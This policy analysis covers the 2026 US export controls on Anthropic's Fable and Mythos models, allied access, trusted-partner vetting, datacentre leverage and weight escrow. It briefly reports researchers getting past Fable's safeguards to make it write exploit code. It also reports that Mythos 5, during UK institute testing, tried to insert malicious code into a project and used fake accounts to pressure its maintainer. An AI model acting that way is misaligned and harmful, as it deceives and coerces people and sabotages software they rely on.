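The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so officials took its warning seriously. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the administration's version, saying that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that the company had refused, and that export controls were a last resort. He said the flaw made a cyber weapon usable. Kessler later denied that the order was based on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said the government had assessed the risks itself.

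Anthropic replied that the method had exposed very little. It had led Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the test, older and rival models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic said its safeguards blocked such work only as a precaution, because defenders do it every day. It added that no developer can yet make a model impossible to misuse, so the same standard would halt almost every new release. CEPA reports that the company also denies it was ever genuinely asked to cooperate. Bove gives Sacks some support on that point, citing a report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

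Anthropic has published far more evidence than the government has, but it ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. Two outside opinions support Anthropic's position. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed the research, concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that both the original and the improved safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

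The government's worry was still reasonable. Fable runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people. If researchers could get past one safeguard within days, officials had reason to ask what the next method would give access to, and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually get past all of them. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, separates two tests a government might apply. It could restrict a model only if the model adds to what an attacker can already do, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a good answer only under the first test. There is a serious argument for the second, since nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. But that test would apply equally to Anthropic's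 competitors, and Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them in the same way.

Hoefer also mentions a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The report had a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

### The terms of the lifting

In a letter of 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing present and future models, and to report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also offered officials early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

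The company also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The new filter blocks harmless programming requests more often than the old one did. Customers abroad therefore got back a slightly less useful product, on terms they had no part in negotiating.

Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. The exact terms of the commitments are secret. For a recipient state, the provision for changed circumstances matters more than the one about commitments, because it allows a new cutoff even if Anthropic keeps every promise. Nothing in the published terms makes a foreign customer's conduct relevant.

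### Protest and criticism

Security specialists objected first. On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, sent an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director. It had more than 40 signatures that evening (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) and nearly 150 two days later (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws (quoted in SC Media). They argued that defenders would obey the ban while attackers used something else, and they asked for an open, scientific way of judging such risks.

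European politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, the French centrist, and Geert Wilders, the Dutch nationalist, responded with calls for AI sovereignty, according to *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026). In Britain, Key (2026) warned in the New Statesman that companies building on American models would fall behind American rivals if such blocks became frequent. The order did not exempt British users, although Britain's own institute had helped to test the model. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in France a few days after the order, but RUSI says they did not discuss it. The German Marshall Fund calls allied governments' reactions mixed and judges that trust between American and European cyber defenders survived.

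The think tanks mostly agreed that the order was a mistake, but for different reasons. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, warns that overly strict controls push buyers towards other suppliers and other countries towards building their own. He cites earlier cases such as night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption. But he also thinks exporting freely would let the technology leak to China and Russia, and he admits he sees no good choice between the two. Chatham House objects mainly to the unpredictability, and argues that shutting out allied safety institutes leaves everyone less ready for a shared crisis.

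RUSI is more concerned with the process. A small group in Washington was deciding who could use these models, by standards outsiders could not see, and each developer had to negotiate with the government alone. A developer in that position cannot promise foreign customers much. RUSI suggests published criteria for starting a review and for naming trusted partners, so that foreign governments would at least know what was expected of them.

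### What customers have done since

There is much less evidence that anyone changed suppliers. James Lewis, also writing for CEPA, says that European and Asian customers "now look to other, less erratic sources", but gives no figures. Four days after the order, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute predicted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) that customers would see the same risk of a cutoff in future models from OpenAI and Google. Law firms have since advised clients to cover sudden government suspensions in their contracts and to have a substitute model ready, but it is unclear from this how many clients have done so.

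Some governments changed suppliers at about the same time. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision, and its German counterpart made a similar change. The German Marshall Fund cites both as signs of where Europe is heading. Neither decision concerned Anthropic's models, and agencies rarely choose such a system in a few weeks, so the suspension is unlikely to have caused either.

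New projects are no better as evidence. RUSI mentions a group of companies, including BAE Systems and Babcock, that announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model, but these are only plans, and the companies may well have been preparing them before June. The European Commission's sovereignty package predates the order. The Commission's July action plan on cybersecurity and AI does seek more dependable access to advanced models, but it is also only a plan.

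Customers who wanted to leave could turn to Chinese developers. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations notes that Z.ai and Moonshot released strong open models at almost exactly the same time. Washington could not cut off access to downloaded copies. The models were also cheaper, however, so a rise in their use after June would not by itself show that people feared another cutoff. Better evidence would be a government tender that cites the June order, or a fall in foreign spending on American models that price and quality cannot explain.

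It may be too early to tell. German utilities cancelled their American enrichment contracts as late as 1979, five years after the US government stopped taking new orders. Software customers can switch faster, but the models came back before most of them could have arranged a replacement.

### Whether Washington was coercing anyone abroad

Elly Rostoum, who wrote the first of the two CEPA articles, concludes that the United States has shown AI access to be "a foreign policy lever". This goes further than the evidence. Coercion involves a demand, and there is no sign that Washington asked any foreign government for anything in June. It wanted changes from an American company, and allies lost access because the legal restriction Commerce used to get those changes applied to them.

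The government's quarrel with Anthropic had begun months earlier, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation no American company had received before. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. In August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's designation as unlawful, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her remark that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate". Her ruling did not cover the export order, so it does not establish why Commerce acted. The government soon asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its new model, which is some evidence that the order was not purely a vendetta. Safety concerns and political hostility probably both played a part.

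A cutoff with a domestic motive is in one respect worse for a recipient state than coercion, because a coerced state can give way and get the service back. In June, foreign governments had nothing to concede and could not have avoided the cutoff by behaving better. By the standard of an access guarantee, the cutoff was wrongful for every foreign customer that had kept to the terms of use, even if the safety concern was genuine.

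The direct harm was probably small. Fable had been on sale for three days, so few organisations could have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's older models were still available. If access to the best model is worth 10 a year, as in the earlier example, and the older model is worth 8, going without the better one for 18 days is a loss of about 0.1, far less than the 4 a year that the state gained by relying on foreign models. The same order would do far more damage if a ministry had built its services around one model for two years, or if the order covered all of a company's models.

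The speed of the cutoff is more worrying than its length. Even Adobe's Venezuelan users had three weeks' notice, while Fable's users had a few hours at most and Anthropic had not much longer. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the director of the CIA compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons on the day the controls ended. An administration that sees them that way will not readily give up the power to act as quickly again.

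Foreign users may also have been lucky that the shutdown was so broad. Because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, American businesses lost the models too, and Americans led the protest. Commerce then restored access to Mythos for American organisations first. HSF Kramer notes that during the suspension Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can check nationality the next time such a letter arrives, it could cut off only foreigners, and fewer people in Washington would have a reason to complain on their behalf.

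## Trusted-partner lists and the halt to British model testing

After lifting the June controls, the US government kept influencing who could use the strongest American models, mostly by asking developers to hold a new model back or show it only to approved organisations. These requests attract less protest than a cutoff because they take no service away from anyone, but they can still leave an ally without the newest model for months.

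### How the government came to approve the partners

Anthropic drew up the first list of trusted partners itself. In April 2026 it gave about 50 partners in Project Glasswing access to Mythos Preview, including large technology, security and financial companies. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that an expansion announced in June would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

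The government's own process began with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June. In May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), it had already announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the order, the White House would set up a voluntary process for developers to share a model with the government 30 days before wider release. In the order, the White House also promised that this process would not become a "licensing regime".

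Three weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). OpenAI agreed, and began a limited preview on 26 June. That day, its executives said the voluntary process did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. But they had just watched Anthropic lose its two newest models to an export order, so they had good reason to agree.

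By July the government was also vetting the companies' own lists. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that Glasswing and OpenAI's similar scheme, Daybreak, needed official approval for their partners through a programme called Gold Eagle. An administration official replied that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*). That may be formally true, since a company can refuse a request, but a foreign ministry hoping to join would be unwise to rely on that assurance.

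### What an applicant can find out

Anthropic publishes some of its criteria. Security teams and life scientists can apply through two verification programmes, and customers must normally let the company keep their data for 30 days so it can check for misuse.

Much less is public about the government's criteria. In August officials met technology companies to finalise the review process, which was to cover only "closed" models, those their developers tightly control. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the White House would ever release the details. It still had not done so on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know: which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information's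 *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes similar confusion among American companies about the "trusted partner" programme, which gives members the most advanced models before the public.

There seems to be no published way to appeal. An excluded organisation can ask the developer to reconsider, but the developer and the government may each say the other made the decision. A lawsuit would also be harder than in June. Legion LegalTech could point to a written directive when it sued over the export order, but a judge asked to review a voluntary arrangement might find no official decision to overturn. The G-77 distrusted the conditions for using the nuclear fuel reserves, but it could at least read and dispute them.

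### The British institute loses early access

The AI Security Institute is a British government body, founded in 2023, that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Developers let it test their models before release, though no law requires them to.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the UK AI Security Institute access, according to a Financial Times report cited by Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic's announcement limited the model to "a set of US organisations" and said the company was working with the American government to include more partners, both in the US and abroad. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued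 to work closely with developers, including Anthropic.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An unnamed senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the developers are American companies, and the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper that summarised the British coverage, mentions a more political reason, President Trump's statement that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

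Published accounts disagree about what came first. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House's order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but the model had been out for more than three weeks when Politico's story appeared. The request may predate the reports of it. The American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", and Anthropic's announcement on 1 September already mentioned coordinating with the government. However, the institute tested OpenAI's Astra model in the first days of September. Either American officials had already finished with Astra, or they applied the policy less consistently than the official claimed.

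The British government did not publish a detailed case for regaining access, but it had clear reasons to want it. The institute's job is to give governments a scientific understanding of what these models can do, which it can't do without access to them. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had also promised at the United Nations to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common safety standards, which would be difficult if his government had not seen the systems those standards would cover.

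The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI. Butcher relays that the institute would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reuters got no immediate response from Trump's representatives or the two companies it contacted, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Without an American explanation, it is unclear whether Narayan's lobbying changed the policy or the American tests had finished. It is also unclear whether any other country benefits.

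British ministries and businesses could still use the models on general sale, so the halt in testing was a much smaller loss than the June suspension. It is worrying for other allies mainly because Britain was so well placed. Bloomberg calls the institute the best-funded government AI body in the world, and its findings are useful to the developers and to Washington. A government with nothing similar to offer would probably have waited longer.

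### The case for testing at home first

Security is a serious argument for releasing such models in stages. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test. Officials who learned this would naturally want to repair those systems before anyone else received the model. Security researchers similarly tell a software company about a flaw privately and publish it only after the company has had time to fix it. Adding partners also creates more places where someone could steal or misuse access.

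Testing a model can itself be dangerous. In July, during the British institute's own security tests, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm but calls the incident serious, and the institute has since strengthened its safeguards. Nothing published suggests that the incident led to the White House's request, though an American official could fairly have raised it. The incident is also an argument for letting the institute continue testing, since it investigated what happened and published what it learned.

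The argument for a head start is good while American defenders make their repairs, but it weakens afterwards because British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones and have the same flaws to fix. They lose little by waiting unless an attacker has a comparable model, in which case every week of delay leaves them exposed while American systems get safer. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, made the related argument before the NATO summit in July that allies can have any capability their adversaries have if they move first. A fixed period, such as the 30 days in the executive order, would give American defenders their head start and let allies know when it would end, but the request to withhold models from Britain had no published end date.

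### What a delay or a weaker version costs

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that the United States may treat AI models as it has treated some weapons, keeping the best for itself and selling allies a lesser grade. The allies' versions might arrive late, do less, or come with monitoring and a right to withdraw them. The essay adds that a provider can change a model on its own servers at any time, whereas a fighter aircraft stays much the same after delivery.

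The technical difference between grades can be small. As in June, Anthropic's current Fable is Mythos with extra safeguards for hacking and biology (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). In the company's own tests of general scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. A tax office would lose almost nothing by having the lesser grade, but a cyber defence agency would lose a great deal, because the safeguards block much of the work it wants the model for.

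Delay matters most to the same agencies. On one of Anthropic's hacking tests, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 76.3% (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*). Mythos 5.1 was the newest version for 69 days, and the British institute went without it for about 40 of them, if its access returned when the Telegraph reported the reversal. At that pace, a partner that always received new versions ten weeks late would never have the current one, even if it was never cut off.

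A state that receives a lesser version can also tolerate less risk of a real cutoff. In the earlier example, with access worth 10 a year, self-reliance 6 and a cutoff year −20, a state could accept an annual cutoff risk of about 13%. If the version it receives is worth only 7, and *p* is the annual risk of a cutoff, reliance is worth 7(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 7 − 27*p*. This exceeds 6 only while *p* is below 1/27, a little under 4%. If the version is worth less than 6, the state should keep its own programme even if it is certain it will never be cut off. A promise that covers only cutoffs therefore doesn't protect the quality of access, which is much of what the state gives up its programme to get.

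A downgrade may also be difficult to prove. A recipient could run the same 200 test tasks every month. With scores around 60% to 75%, two results would typically differ by four or five points by chance, so a drop as large as the gap between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 would stand out. But repeating the tests would only reveal a model that gets worse. A recipient given the lesser grade from the start would see steady scores, and would also need to test the best version to know what it was missing. Britain can make that comparison because the British institute has early access, but most other states have to rely on the developer's published scores.

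The clearest division in 2026 was between American organisations and everyone else, but it did not apply to every model, and it is too early to say that Washington has a settled system for grading countries. The restricted versions also did not keep a large lead for long. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) dates the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 to 22 September. With its safeguards off, that model did better than Mythos 5.1 on both of the hacking tests for which Anthropic lists scores. Security teams can apply to use its advanced hacking abilities, so three weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1, an excluded ally mainly lacked permission to use a model without the safeguards.

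### What allies asked for and what they received

The European Union wanted access to Mythos. On 1 July a Commission spokesperson said the Commission hoped to intensify talks with Anthropic about joining Glasswing. In the meantime, the spokesperson said, it had OpenAI's security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. An EU delegation was in Washington to arrange regular talks on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. The spokesperson added that European legislation was "not up for negotiation".

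Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should have a say in the rules, so that they could apply similar standards instead of having controls imposed on them. By September people in the Emirates could buy Fable 5.1, according to the technology site tbreak, but Mythos 5.1 was still available only to American organisations.

European members of NATO also pressed for access to Mythos. At first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it. Stanciuc expected the subject to barely come up officially at the alliance's July summit in Ankara, though Politico had reported that it was a background concern at the meeting.

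Britain had the clearest success by December because its early testing had been restored. All these allies could buy Fable 5.2, and in November Anthropic opened applications for Mythos 5.2 to "vetted organizations". The announcement did not limit applications to Americans. This is better than in September, but Anthropic does not say which countries' organisations it has accepted. No one has publicly confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency has received the access Anthropic offered in June.

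None of these allies appears to have a published commitment about the next model. *Chicago Policy Review* proposes a framework that would set out what determines each ally's grade of access, when Washington may restrict that access, and what protects the ally from a sudden withdrawal. In return, allies would accept common security standards, report incidents and control who uses the models. Sharaf had asked for something similar, and American officials could grant most of it without giving up their right to test a model first.

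## Datacentres and supply chains as security for access

A state that can't get a binding promise of access can still try to ensure that a cutoff would hurt the supplier. After Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht proposed in *Cut Off* that American allies offer cheap or guaranteed electricity to American data centres on their soil, in return for contracts in which the companies commit to keep supplying frontier models. The allies would cut off the electricity if the companies stopped supplying the models, which makes the data centre a hostage in the sense described earlier.

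Leicht doubts that being a good customer will be enough to secure a country's access. Microsoft can serve one more office-software customer at almost no cost, but every answer from a frontier model uses chips that are already scarce, and he expects Washington to favour American buyers. He also doesn't expect falling costs to help much, because the newest model keeps getting more expensive even as last year's becomes cheap. A state that supplies power and a site for a datacentre at least adds to the capacity it wants to use.

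### Who loses if the deal breaks

Suppose an American company spends $10 billion on such a data centre, with $7 billion going to chips and $3 billion to the building and its power connections. If other customers later offer more for its computing power, the company can stop serving the state immediately. The state can switch off the electricity the same day. The company then earns nothing from the site and has to compete for power elsewhere.

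The threat weakens as the equipment ages. If the chips lose their value evenly over five years and the building over twenty, the company would forfeit $10 billion on opening day but only $3.8 billion four years later. If it could gain $5 billion by breaking the deal, the threat would no longer deter it after a little over three years. Replacing a fifth of the chips every year would keep them worth about half their purchase price on average. The contract would also have to stop the company from shipping the chips home. Otherwise it could remove them before breaking the deal and lose little more than the building. Both the cloud company and the developer would have to sign, because a developer that rents its computing power could otherwise break the deal and leave the cloud company with the loss.

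A state that switches off the power to a datacentre also hurts itself if its own hospitals and businesses use the site. It might do better to take over the machines and run an open-weight model on them, if the company has not locked them. That would provide a fallback, but few foreign companies would build there again.

If Washington orders the cutoff, the company loses the customer because of the order and the data centre when the customer retaliates. Leicht expects the US government to face "an angry lobby of domestic tech companies". For this to work, the customer state should not cut the data centre's power at once, since a company that has already lost both has little reason to lobby. A deadline of, say, sixty days would keep up the pressure, but the state would have to rely on its fallback in the meantime.

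The company's lawyers would probably want a clause excusing it when a government forces it to cut off access. The data centre would then give no protection against a government order, but without the clause the company would carry a risk it cannot control and want to be paid for it. A 5% annual chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $500 million a year, which the state would have to cover through cheaper electricity or otherwise. Leicht accepts that the terms must match the investors' risk and is optimistic that the rush for capacity will make a deal possible, but the protection will cost most where a cutoff is most likely.

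The June suspension is the closest test so far of Leicht's lobbying argument. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, points out that the administration issued the order while promoting American AI exports, so the commercial cost did not stop it. The industry was not united either. Amazon, which builds data centres around the world, employed the researchers whose finding had alarmed officials. In August, after the controls had ended, the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) published a letter objecting that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gave customers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. In Leicht's defence, no company stood to lose a foreign data centre in June, and one that did would have pushed harder. The controls also lasted only 18 days. A lobby may well shorten a cutoff that it can't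 prevent, which is useful to a recipient that can manage without access until then.

### Leicht's three levels of protection

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht separates three risks, which he calls getting gouged, pinched and cut off. He proposes a separate remedy for each, so that a state worried about prices does not pay for a whole independent industry.

The remedy for price rises is competition. A state should buy from several suppliers, avoid data centres that can run only one developer's models, and own the software that connects models to its services so that it can switch between them. This is hard to reconcile with the proposal to host data centres as security for access. In *The Future of AI Export Deals*, Leicht describes data centres as the part of a deal that ties the buyer down most, especially if they contain chips a developer has designed for its own models. He adds that computing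 sold as "sovereign" still needs maintenance and a continuing supply of models. A state that has committed its spare electricity to one company's site therefore gains leverage over that company but also becomes dependent on it.

Rationing is harder to prevent because a provider, like an oil exporter, can invent a shortage that no contract covers. Leicht recommends drawing on data centres in several places, such as the Gulf, Norway and the home country. A state could also build enough computing capacity of its own, at considerable cost. A data centre at home would make rationing easier to detect if the contract reserved a fixed share of its output for the host.

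Leicht concedes that no state can entirely avoid the risk of a cutoff. In his view, a country that ran its whole economy on its own models and chips in peacetime would run out of money before an emergency came. He would limit full protection to national security, using secure government data centres and matching contracts. For everything else, he thinks a close ally should keep a weaker developer in business as a shared fallback, as European states might do with the French company Mistral. He warns governments against protecting such a company by making ministries and businesses use its products, because that would leave everyone with worse AI even in years without a cutoff.

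Buying from several American suppliers also helps protect customers from some government orders. The June order covered two models from one company, and customers who could switch to OpenAI or Google had a good substitute. An order covering all American developers would leave customers with the weaker ally or with Chinese models.

### The exporter's side

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), Leicht and three colleagues urge Washington to make the United States the world's default supplier of AI before China can offer a credible alternative. They argue that companies left to themselves will favour the richest buyers and quick chip sales, so the government should concentrate on treaty allies and important undecided states in the Global South. The government would bring exporters together in consortia, use diplomacy to encourage demand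 and answer worries about sovereignty, and help finance projects where capital is scarce.

This strategy gives Washington a reason to keep its customers content. But it also aims to establish American technology before there are good alternatives, and a cutoff is so harmful because customers lack alternatives. Leicht responds that allies who find the offer intolerable will waste money on their own models, and America will lose the sales.

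Lending to a project abroad could give the US government a financial stake that private data centres don't, because the government as well as the company would lose money if an order ruined the project. But Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance reports that the Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank, which would do much of the lending, are hard to use effectively. Their loans would also have to be very large to matter in a security emergency.

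The US government already has a programme to support exports of packages that combine hardware, data, models and applications. Groups of companies submitted 78 proposals, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Lawfare observes that the White House has not made clear whether partners may run non-American models on these systems, which many of them consider essential to sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has told foreign governments that they would own the equipment. *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI* calls this "ownership-with-conditions", because Washington would keep its leverage over upgrades, replacements and access to frontier models.

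### Chip equipment, materials and memory

A few allies could threaten the supply chain of the whole American technology industry, not just one data centre. Brookings points out that the industry depends on Europe, Japan and South Korea for optics, wafers, materials, high-bandwidth memory and the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States cannot match China's scale without its allies' demand and production. If that is right, Washington has a strong interest in its allies' cooperation.

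These threats would take effect at different speeds. AI processors need memory, so a halt in memory shipments would slow production once stocks ran out. A halt in shipments of lithography machines would leave the installed ones running and would take years to have its full effect. Neither would be as fast as cutting off access to a model on a company's servers. The allied government would also have to order its own manufacturers to stop selling to some of their best customers, and a chip shortage would affect allied buyers as well as American ones.

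Brookings opposes using these positions to apply pressure because doing so would invite a confrontation. It expects Washington to react even to a modest joint effort by middle powers. The United States could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors or use its security relationships to discourage participants. Leicht says the Trump administration combines different kinds of American leverage and has threatened to withhold intelligence to settle trade disputes. In such a dispute, an ally that relies on American defence could lose far more than access to a model.

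Brookings would instead make the mutual dependence more visible and better organised, so that both sides have a reason for restraint. This is sensible, but mutual dependence restrains Washington only if it thinks its allies might withhold what it needs from them. Allies can realistically either make that threat openly or leave it unspoken, and leaving it unspoken seems better for any that want to preserve the alliance.

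### What the Pax Silica texts promise

None of the main published texts of the US-led Pax Silica initiative appears to promise anyone access to models, though the initiative looks like the natural place to exchange help with supply chains for that access. Seven countries signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), and the number had reached 25 by August 2026.

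In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This is only a promise to try, and it doesn't define a trusted partner or specify a model, quantity or period. The declaration names frontier models only in a list of fields in which the signatories encourage partnerships. In the December text, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, the signatories wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", a phrase a recipient could have quoted against a cutoff. A later version published by the Lithuanian government says "excessive dependencies" instead. The sentence on access is the same in both.

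By August, 35 countries had signed a separate statement from June, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. It is no firmer a commitment, since the signatories only intend to work together to "expand access to AI compute" and advance innovation in trusted models.

On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India, Japan and Singapore, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they stressed "mutually beneficial access" to emerging technologies and proposed five working groups. Most of the declaration is about protecting sensitive technology, and it calls for stronger enforcement of national rules to do so. A government could cite that call to defend a cutoff. The American rule requiring new licences for Singapore's chip imports took effect four days after the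 signing.

Signing the Pax Silica declaration did not exempt Europe from the controls on Anthropic's models either. They were still in force on 25 June, the date of the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports a State Department representative's comments on the controls. The representative said that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive" and that Pax Silica was built on that understanding.

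A member state might even lose its other suppliers. In August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) described a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries. Brookings explains that the letter ruled out membership in "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organization founded in July, but the wording could also cover a joint project among middle powers, such as the shared fallback Leicht recommends. It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter.

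ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* finds few tangible results so far, though it considers some notable. The initiative is only a year old, and its working groups could still negotiate terms of access. Members with something Washington needs would do well to ask for those terms before committing their minerals, factories or land.

### Leverage that may work only once

The Stanford programme warns that a nation may get to threaten or use its leverage only once before providers diversify away from it. If a state shut down a data centre, every company would then charge more to build there or go elsewhere. The United States lost uranium enrichment customers in much the same way after 1974.

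A supporter of Leicht's plan could reply that a deterrent can work without being used, and that diversifying takes time. A company might replace one site within a few years, but replacing Europe's lithography industry would take much longer, and until then the threat could be repeated. Both replies are good, but even an unused threat can persuade a company to start looking for another site.

Leverage that a state can use only once is less useful against small breaches, because the state will save it for a complete cutoff. The provider can then raise prices a little, deliver new versions a few weeks late or move the state down the queue, and none of these steps alone will justify switching off a data centre. Contracts with several suppliers are a better defence against such breaches than any asset held as security, because the state can move some of its business to another supplier and move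 it back later.

### States with little to offer

The Stanford programme thinks bargaining for access is most viable for countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, and sees no clear leverage for the rest. Even Brazil now faces the November licence rule, which exempts American buyers and so makes it easier for Brazil to host an American company's data centre than to own one.

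A poorer state can also offer land, but its citizens may object. In November tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields (Maxwell, 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*). Protests on that scale also make the host's promise less believable, since a later government might close the site or renegotiate the terms. A company would then pay less for the land or promise less in return.

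For importers without a large wealth fund or gigawatts of spare power, Leicht suggests working out exactly which AI capabilities they need and assembling groups of buyers who know what they want. Developers have too few staff to do this work in every country, so a small state that does it could win a better contract than its size would suggest. But the work would not give the state anything to withhold if the other side broke the contract.

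## Model weights held in escrow

A state that cannot punish a broken promise of AI access could ask the provider to put a copy of its model's weights in escrow. Custodians would hold the copy and have to let the state run it if someone wrongly cut off access. The state would not need leverage over anyone when that happened, but it would need computers to run the model on.

No complete plan for holding model weights in escrow seems to have been published, but most of the parts exist. Software buyers have long used escrow for source code, and Microsoft's Swiss repository is a version of it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, comes closest to a plan for weights. He describes a project led by the United States and its allies that would train frontier models and might transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member country.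 These hosts would adapt the model and sell access to it at home, while an international agency watched for copying and dangerous modifications. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that ships fuel to power stations. Unlike in escrow, the hosts would run the model from the start, so no custodian would hold the weights for later release.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a lock that a custodian could use. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and nobody could deploy the model until an oversight body supplied the key. The lock is meant to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, but it could also keep weights in escrow sealed until access is cut off. Combining these parts with security hardware already on sale gives a full design, although no government or company appears to have proposed it in this form.

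### What the provider deposits

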